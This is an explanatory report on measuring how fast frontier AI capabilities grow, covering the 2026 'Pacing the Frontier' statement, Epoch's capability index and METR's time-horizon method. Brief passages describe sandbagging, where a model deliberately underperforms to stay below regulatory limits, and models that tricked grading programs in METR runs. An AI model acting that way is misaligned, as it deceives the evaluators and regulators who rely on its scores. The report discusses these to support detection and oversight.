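# Measuring the pace of frontier AI development: what existing tools can do and what makes them costly to adopt

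## What measuring the pace of AI means, and who needs the measurement

On July 28, 2026, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Eventually 1,386 people signed it, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They warned that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort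 to develop those tools.

The signatories wanted the option to slow AI development but, as *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out, did not yet ask anyone to do so. By September some of them wanted an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said development needed to slow. To slow development by a chosen amount, somebody has to know how fast it is going.

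A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether its developer has released it or uses it only in-house. The pace of AI development is how fast frontier models become more capable. Developers create a model through training, in which chips process enormous amounts of text, code and practice problems and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Inference is running the finished model to do a job. Training and inference both use compute, the processing that AI chips do, which engineers count in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Testers usually measure a model's capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare its score with those of other models.

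The signatories worry most about AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the necessary skills into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (deciding which experiments are worth running). It finds that AI is improving quickly at both, with clearer evidence for engineering. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, the pace of development could increase. IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only sustain the present trend, or that a shortage of data would hold progress back. Distinguishing these cases requires measurements taken over time.

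### Measuring, slowing and proving

Discussions of "pacing" tend to conflate measuring the pace of AI development, slowing it, and proving to a rival that one has slowed. Any of these can happen without the others.

Anthropic plans to slow its AI development without measuring the pace. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and the delay could grow. Anthropic can follow this rule by counting days, without a capability score, but it won't know how much the wait has slowed its research. Two weeks may make almost no difference if a new model contributes little to research at first, and a large difference if the model would have done most of the work. Competitors who read the announcement also have to take Anthropic's word that it is waiting.

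An auditor can verify how a company uses its compute without measuring the pace of its AI development. If an auditor confirmed that a company spends 70% of its compute on serving customers, we would know that at most 30% goes to research, but capability could still rise quickly if the company's researchers found more efficient methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore treats restrictions on research inputs, safeguards and verification as separate parts of any pacing plan. He considers capability measurements "required for some proposals and highly desirable for all proposals".

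The word "pacing" creates a further difficulty. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post from the AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified capability level. Altman, quoted by Huamani and Chan, said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Both statements compare actual progress with progress in the absence of intervention, which no tool can observe. Tools can measure the actual pace, but finding a policy's effect on it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. IFP allows that AI research under its version of pacing might improve capabilities much faster than today, so a rising pace would not by itself show that pacing had failed.

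### Level, rate and acceleration

To measure the pace of AI, testers could, for example, combine many benchmarks into one score and apply it every six months to the best model in existence at the time.

| Date | Best score | Gain over six months | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 130 | | |
| July 1 | 142 | 12 | |
| January 1, one year on | 160 | 18 | 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5 |

The score of 160 is a level, which can be measured with one round of testing. The gain of 18 points in six months is a rate, which requires two rounds. The acceleration factor is the present pace divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. It requires at least three rounds because it compares two rates. Here it is 1.5, meaning that progress was one and a half times as fast in the second half-year as in the first.

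In practice three rounds are too few, because errors grow at each step of the calculation. If every score is uncertain by 2 points either way, the level is 160 give or take 2, an error of little more than 1%, but the latest gain could be anything from 14 to 22 points. The acceleration factor could be anything from 14 ÷ 16, or about 0.9, which would mean progress had slowed slightly, to 22 ÷ 8, or 2.75, which would mean its pace had nearly tripled. So tests that measure the level precisely can still fail to show whether AI progress is speeding up. Testers can narrow the range with more models, more benchmarks or a longer wait, though waiting is little help to anyone worried about a sudden acceleration.

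The measured pace depends on dates as much as scores. Suppose the developer released the July model on July 1 but had been using it internally since May 1. The first 12 points then took four months, at 3 points a month, and the next 18 took eight months, at 2.25 points a month. The factor falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so the apparent acceleration becomes a slowdown even though the scores are the same. An outsider who sees only release dates cannot detect this error.

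IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trendline, while data from the independent research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Both datasets show capability rising, but they differ on whether the rise is accelerating. Acceleration is what the signatories are worried about, and it is the hardest of the three quantities to measure.

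### Are the tools missing?

The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project replied a week later that the US government could require American companies to pace themselves "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". IFP holds that the threat of legal action may make enforcement feasible within one country without new technology. It also holds that reliable agreements between countries would today require intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or closing data centers.

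These positions are closer than they look because they differ in scope. The statement concerns "frontier-wide" progress, which covers every leading company in every country, while the AI Futures Project addresses one government and its own companies. In its simplest option, the government orders companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. A regulator could enforce that order without a capability score. The group concedes that companies could meanwhile stockpile training data and keep making inference more efficient. Between countries, it expects that without preparation each side might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. IFP similarly fears that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

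There is some evidence that one country could act now, although nobody has tried the inference-only rule, and the people who proposed it call their proposals tentative, the product of most of a week's work. The evidence comes from the US government's treatment of its own companies in the summer of 2026. By Nolan's account, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had triggered the restrictions on Anthropic. The US government can evidently act quickly, but both interventions restricted access to products, and a developer may still use a model for its own research when customers cannot use it. The government may also be unwilling to act. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump rejected the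 September calls for a slowdown.

There is still disagreement over whether one country should slow down alone. IFP warns that enforcement only in the US may put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and borrowing American methods. That would give the US some room to slow down, but the estimate is the group's own guess, and the case for slowing alone depends heavily on it.

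The two groups mostly agree on measurement. The AI Futures Project wants the government to develop a robust way of measuring frontier capabilities, so that it can tighten or relax limits on compute as results come in. IFP finds policymakers "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast the pace" of change. A government needs a measuring tool to hold development to a chosen speed, though it can order a full stop, or a delay of unknown effect, without one.

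### Who needs the measurement

Developers already have most of the data. A company can test its unreleased models, count the experiments its researchers run and see which experiments an AI system designed. It needs to measure its own pace to judge whether its safety work is keeping up, but also has an interest in how the figure looks to investors, customers and regulators.

A developer's own government needs a measure of the pace of AI development to decide when to step in. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should step in before anyone develops a system that is catastrophically dangerous or able to automate AI research. Without visibility into developers' work, officials might not learn that such a model existed until after its release. The paper also recommends tracking progress abroad.

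Before the present alarm, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build permanent systems for following AI, much as they follow inflation. They distinguished measurement, gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. (Estimating a rate or an acceleration, unlike a level, requires monitoring.) Without such systems, they predicted, the gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen, unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking, and the private sector would pay for measurement schemes that suited its own interests.

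They also ruled out privileged access to corporate information, so a government would see only what an ordinary customer could. That limit was reasonable in 2021, when published papers and public benchmarks covered much of the field, but it now excludes information that policymakers need. IFP's list of what policymakers should know in 2026 includes how internal models differ from public ones, how often a human reviews an AI system's work, and how a company divides its compute. The law requires companies to disclose hardly any of this. Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic and its Head of Public Benefit, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

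A foreign government that has agreed to a limit needs only to know whether the other side is keeping to it, and it will discount anything the other side's companies or officials tell it. Competing companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Nolan reported that they want neutral guidance with government backing, which could be used to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

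The public needs the measurement because the decision about the pace of AI development is partly its own. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who argued that voters and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about the pace without the information to do so. They also need a source they can believe. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that independent audits would remain "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish what they are committing to. There are also reasons to doubt official sources. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to report informally to a White House office. The center is part of the Commerce Department and is apparently the body formerly called the Center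 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

### Five tests for a measuring tool

A useful tool has to track what matters, deliver results in time, resist gaming, be affordable for its users, and reveal no more information than necessary.

Benchmarks often miss important capabilities, as *The Closing Window* acknowledges, and a model may gain many points on school mathematics without becoming any better at AI research. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests a capability score that emphasizes risky skills such as AI R&D automation. It also calls the pace an imperfect proxy for risk, which is its underlying concern. A fast gain with good safeguards may be safer than a slow one without them.

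How quickly a result is needed depends on the decision it informs. A yearly report may be enough for setting a research budget, but it is too infrequent for supervising a 14-day wait. In the worst case IFP considers, jumps as large as the one Mythos brought in cybersecurity would come every week or every day, so even a monthly figure would describe models their developer had already replaced.

If a high score brings tighter limits, a company has a reason to make its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks, to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to sandbag. It also recommends keeping some benchmarks private. All these checks require access to the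 company's internal models.

Measurement takes money, skilled staff and compute, and it can delay a model's release if the developer has to wait for testers to finish. Altman has said that safety measures such as monitoring have "significant costs", though he thought pacing was worth it.

Disclosure can also do harm, and how much depends largely on who receives the information. IFP thinks that general facts about how AI improves are fairly harmless to publish, because the leading companies in the US and China probably know them already, but that details of a new breakthrough could help a rival. Demanding too much disclosure can also make the information less useful. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies had to publish all the code from their safety experiments, they might stop using their best code in them, which would make the results less informative about their real models.

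No tool is likely to do well on all five counts. Under Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, which would put them in a good position to see unreleased models and notice sandbagging, but also to see trade secrets. A score that outsiders compute from public benchmarks exposes no secrets and costs far less, but it leaves out any model that its developer has not let them test.

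## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

A single benchmark can track AI progress only until the best models answer nearly every question correctly, because better models then have little room to score higher. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Much harder benchmarks last longer, but older models all score close to zero on them. To follow the frontier over several years, researchers have to combine results from many benchmarks.

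In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a method for combining results from many benchmarks, with funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, from chess puzzles to software engineering, and counts 264 models with a score.

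### From test results to a score

Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself, copies other results from public leaderboards, and takes many of the older ones from developers' own reports. It rescales the results so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. It also corrects for faulty questions. For example, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of about 40%, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 60%. If testers ran a model at several settings, such as longer and shorter thinking times, Epoch keeps the best result.

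A statistical model then relates each result to three unknowns: the AI model's ability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope.

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

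A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the results at once. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so a model does not score higher just for being newer. Since November 2026 Epoch has used a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each number. The published score is the average of those values, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

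Benchmark results alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected benchmark scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to these two.

Here is a small invented case, in which models A and B are the anchors and C is new.

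| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (130) | 50% | 5% |
| Model B (150) | 88% | 73% |
| Model C (unknown) | 95% | 85% |

Rearranging the formula gives slope × (ability − difficulty) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). On the easy benchmark, the right-hand side is 0 for A and about 2 for B, so the difficulty is 130 and the slope is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. On the hard benchmark, the values are −2.9 and 1.0, so the slope is about 0.20 and the difficulty is 145. C's 95% on the easy benchmark implies an ability of 130 + 2.9 ÷ 0.10 = 159, and its 85% on the hard one implies 145 + 1.7 ÷ 0.20, or about 154.

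Real results often disagree like this, and the fit gives more weight to the more informative benchmark. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, C ends up between 154 and 155. C has nearly saturated the easy benchmark, so one extra percentage point there would raise its implied ability by more than 2 points, compared with 0.4 on the hard benchmark. The easy benchmark therefore has little weight. Once both curves are fitted, an analyst could also estimate the ability of a fourth model that nobody had run on the easy benchmark. The index compares models released years apart in the same way. In practice Epoch is stricter, and scores a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%.

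### Reading the pace from the scores

Epoch AI plots the score of each model that set a new record when it came out against its release date. It then fits a straight line and takes the slope as the pace. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of 26 points in 21 months, or almost 15 points a year. On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI calculated a pace of 14 points a year from all thirteen record-setting models of that period.

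These thirteen are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025, improved by only 6 points a year. The acceleration factor is therefore about 2.3.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the break was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and testing how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, including ECI, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The conclusion held when the analysis was repeated with daily values filled in between releases, so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so it is still unclear whether progress sped up once or has been accelerating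 all along. The three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models intensively. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Telling a faster pace from chance

Suppose the pace doubled again, from 14 to 28 points a year, and that a record-setting model came out every two months. An analyst fits a new line through the new records alone, so as not to mistake a single jump for a faster trend. The standard error of its slope, a measure of how far chance is likely to throw it off, is

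standard error = s ÷ (d × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12))

where n is the number of releases, d the gap between them in years and s the typical distance of a score from the line. To have about a four-in-five chance of telling 28 from 14, with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst needs a standard error of no more than 5 points a year. Epoch's thirteen records scatter by about 1.2 points around their line. With that much noise, three releases give 1.2 ÷ (1/6 × √2) = 5.1, which just fails, and four give 3.2.

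| Typical distance from the line | Releases needed | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 4 | 6 months |
| 2.4 points | 5 | 8 months |
| 4.8 points | 8 | 14 months |

In practice the waits would be even longer, because the analyst in the example knows the old slope exactly and knows when the change happened. A real analyst has to look for the date of the break in the same noisy data, where some date will usually look like a break by chance.

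Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data. Their program estimated when the slope changed and raised an alarm if it increased enough. With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof. On the real data available in late 2025, the program found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold. A regulator using that rule would have missed the one acceleration that Epoch now considers clear, and would also have had false alarms in some years of steady progress.

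### Did Mythos break the trend?

The next possible break came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic computes its own version of the index, AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, an entry in an unofficial guide to the model's documentation, AECI includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

On that scale, Anthropic's models had followed a straight line until Mythos. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the jump was about 8 points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's estimate of the change in slope depends heavily on where the new line begins. The pace rose 1.86-fold if the line begins with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 4.28-fold if it begins with Opus 4.6 (February 2026), though the second figure is based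 on two months of releases.

There are several reasons to doubt that this was a lasting change. Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks. Ramez Naam converted the Mythos score to the public scale and got a smaller jump, although the essay says his conversion may contain errors. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on the old trend line. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. The essay concludes that Mythos was probably an outlier.

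By November there were more models to judge from. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a graph of AECI scores by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found that the scores fit a one-time jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters a lot for pacing, because after a single jump regulators have a more capable model to deal with but as much time as before until the next one.

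Meanwhile, Epoch's public data showed nothing unusual, as IFP noted in August. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line in June, and by mid-August no released model had beaten it. But Mythos Preview is missing from that dataset, so the two sides were partly arguing about different models. In mid-September, Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, almost exactly on the trend line.

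Then Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174. The September trend line, extended to that date, gives about 168, with a 90% prediction range whose upper end is about 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the score notable but "just one data point". Epoch refits every score as new results arrive, and it had since raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169, a change equal to two and a half months of progress at the old pace. Some of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend line may come from such revisions. Its score is the best public evidence so far of a new acceleration, but it would take about three more records like it to make the case.

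An acceleration would not by itself show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, pointed out in November 2026 that the 2024 break was really in OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and was about as large. Epoch's September scores roughly agree: Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, the two breaks are not separate accelerations of the frontier, and there is less reason to expect another.

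### Turning a gap in scores into months

The index can also show how far one group of developers is behind another, by comparing the release date of the trailing group's best model with that of the leading group's first model at least as good. In Epoch's September data, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, with a score of 157.3. The first American model to score that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, so China was a little over four months behind. But the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would mean a lag of seven months at the bottom and less than three at the top. The AI Futures Project's guess of four to eight months overlaps most of that range of lags.

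Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, can be compared with closed ones in the same way. The size of the gap depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI built a separate index for cybersecurity and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to its page *Alexander Barry*, which lists work by its head of capabilities tracking. Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers may tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap in general capability look smaller than it is. Unreleased American models also make that gap look smaller.

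Academic research also lags behind the frontier, which is a problem for officials who rely on it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median study evaluated a model 10.45 ECI points below the best one publicly available at the time, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. The gap was only 3.5 points among studies that stated their test dates, so the larger figure may depend heavily on how the two researchers filled in missing dates.

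### What one number leaves out

ECI has no natural unit, so a score of 160 does not mean that a model can do any particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The scale's arbitrary anchors don't affect the acceleration factor, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor. The shape of the scale is a bigger problem. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could finish. A constant 14 points a year would then mean that task length grows sevenfold every year, which would not feel steady to someone whose job consists of such tasks.

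A single score also hides differences between skills. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Since software engineering matters more for AI R&D automation, which worries the signatories most, the general index may rank models wrongly for that purpose.

Capability scores seem fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Growth at the frontier was also similar, at 1.16 standard deviations a year on ECI and 1.24 on the other index. Two indices could still miss the same capabilities if both consist of tasks that are easy to grade.

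Combining benchmarks delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. People still have to keep writing harder tests, and under Epoch's rule a model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would get no ECI. New benchmarks are also the least well calibrated. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet.

Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, so that a model learns the answers instead of the skill. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 255 studies in which researchers exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT's models within a year. Developers can also deliberately train for the test or publish only their flattering results. Inflating scores by a constant amount would raise measured capability without changing its measured pace, but if developers tune harder for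 the benchmarks every year, part of the measured pace comes from that tuning.

Leaving out unreleased models can have a large effect. In December 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) pointed to an Anthropic post that mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. The gap of about 7 points equals three to five months of progress, depending on whether one uses Anthropic's faster or slower trend. A constant delay before release would only make the public index lag, but a lengthening delay would make progress look slower than it is. A company that is using its best model to speed up its own research has a motive to hold it back for longer.

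### When a score triggers rules

The abuses known so far push scores up, but a law that imposed limits above a certain ECI would reward low scores. Besides sandbagging, a developer could keep testers from collecting the four usable results a score requires. It could also build a specialized model. Epoch acknowledges that such models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field, so a system that excelled only at AI research might stay below the limit. Or the developer could stop just short of the limit. If the limit were 175, a model with a score of 173 and an uncertainty of 3 points would be hard to place on either side. Companies would also have a reason to lobby over the list of benchmarks, since Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves practically doubles its weight.

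Private benchmarks are one remedy, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. But they don't prevent deliberate failure, and they are harder for outsiders to check, which matters when even FrontierMath had so many faulty problems. Another remedy is outside testing. Epoch reports its own evaluations whatever the outcome, which limits cherry-picking, but for a legal threshold, testers would also need access to unreleased models at full strength. A regulator could also set its limit on a narrower index, such as the one Epoch already computes for software engineering. Specialized models would be less likely to score below the limit, but a score from fewer benchmarks is noisier, so the regulator would need more releases to detect a change of pace.

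## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI capability in working time, a more familiar unit than ECI points. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explains that it chose task length because AI systems often seemed to have the knowledge and skill for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together.

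### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first builds a suite of tasks. The January 2026 suite has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that grades the result. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds. Training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) takes about 45 minutes, and repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot about 30 hours.

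METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.

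Next, METR runs the model six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the model tricked the grading program instead of doing the work, and they rescore those runs. The runs alone should take about a day, but with breakdowns and checks, the evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, the same type that Epoch uses, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty:

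ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how much its chances fall each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so

50% time horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. With t in hours, log₂(t) is 0 for the one-hour tasks, so α = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39. For the eight-hour tasks, log₂(t) is 3 and ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) is −0.41, so β = (1.39 + 0.41) ÷ 3 = 0.60. The 50% horizon is 2^(1.39 ÷ 0.60), or about 5 hours, and the 80% horizon is one hour. In practice, METR fits the curve to all the tasks at once and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

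A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average, so a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would be faster.

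A 50% chance of success is also too low for many jobs. Writing for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, noted that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI is at least 98% reliable. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than it has in total.

### From horizons to a pace

To find the pace, METR plots the horizons of successive frontier models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which is a straight line if the horizons are on a logarithmic scale:

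log₂(horizon) = a + b × date

If the date is in years, b is the number of doublings per year. With a doubling time of D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ D) each year, which is about 3.3 for D = 7 and about 10 for D = 3.6. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would become 11 hours at the slower rate and about 100 hours at the faster one.

On this scale, a steady doubling time counts as a constant pace, even though task length grows by more hours each year. The acceleration factor is the old doubling time divided by the new one. A change from 7 months to 3.6 would be an acceleration factor of 1.9, close to the 2.3 that Epoch's index gives for the arrival of reasoning models.

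### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gave the first estimate in March 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. GPT-2, the earliest model on the chart, could do tasks of about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which METR added that April, had a horizon of nearly two hours. If the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI could within five years do many tasks that take people a month.

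In January 2026, METR changed its test by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. This raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. GPT-4's estimated horizon shrank by a third to a half, depending on the version, while GPT-5's grew by 55%. The measured pace therefore rose by about a quarter, largely because the tasks had changed. The difference is within the margin of error, but a regulator watching for an acceleration could easily mistake the effect of a new test for faster progress. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks in both versions, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

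The new suite was adequate for only a few months. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. In early March, it corrected a calculation error and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but the results on individual tasks were hard to dismiss. By Cotra's count, 19 of the software engineering tasks were longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

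METR had too few long tasks to measure Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon reliably. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or nearly ten months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

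METR's next update, on November 20, 2026, included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

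Whether that is an acceleration depends on the earlier estimate one chooses.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Acceleration factor to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 1.9 |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold | 1.2 |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold | 0.8 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | |

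The pace is nearly double that of the original trend but slower than the steepest trend in the January data. The tasks also changed between estimates, so neither comparison isolates the change in pace. The update is good evidence that fast exponential growth has continued, but not that it sped up during 2026.

The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Deciding what to test is much closer to research taste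 than repairing a program is, so these results matter a good deal for AI R&D automation. However, these ratings are not in units of time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Why the tool wears out

METR can locate the 50% point only if it has tasks that the model often fails. In the worked example, if the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks rose from 40% to 60%, the curve would flatten and the estimated horizon would jump from 5 hours to 19, far beyond the longest task in the example. With ten eight-hour tasks, two more successes would cause this jump. METR's Joel Becker described the same problem with Opus 4.6 to the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the first estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

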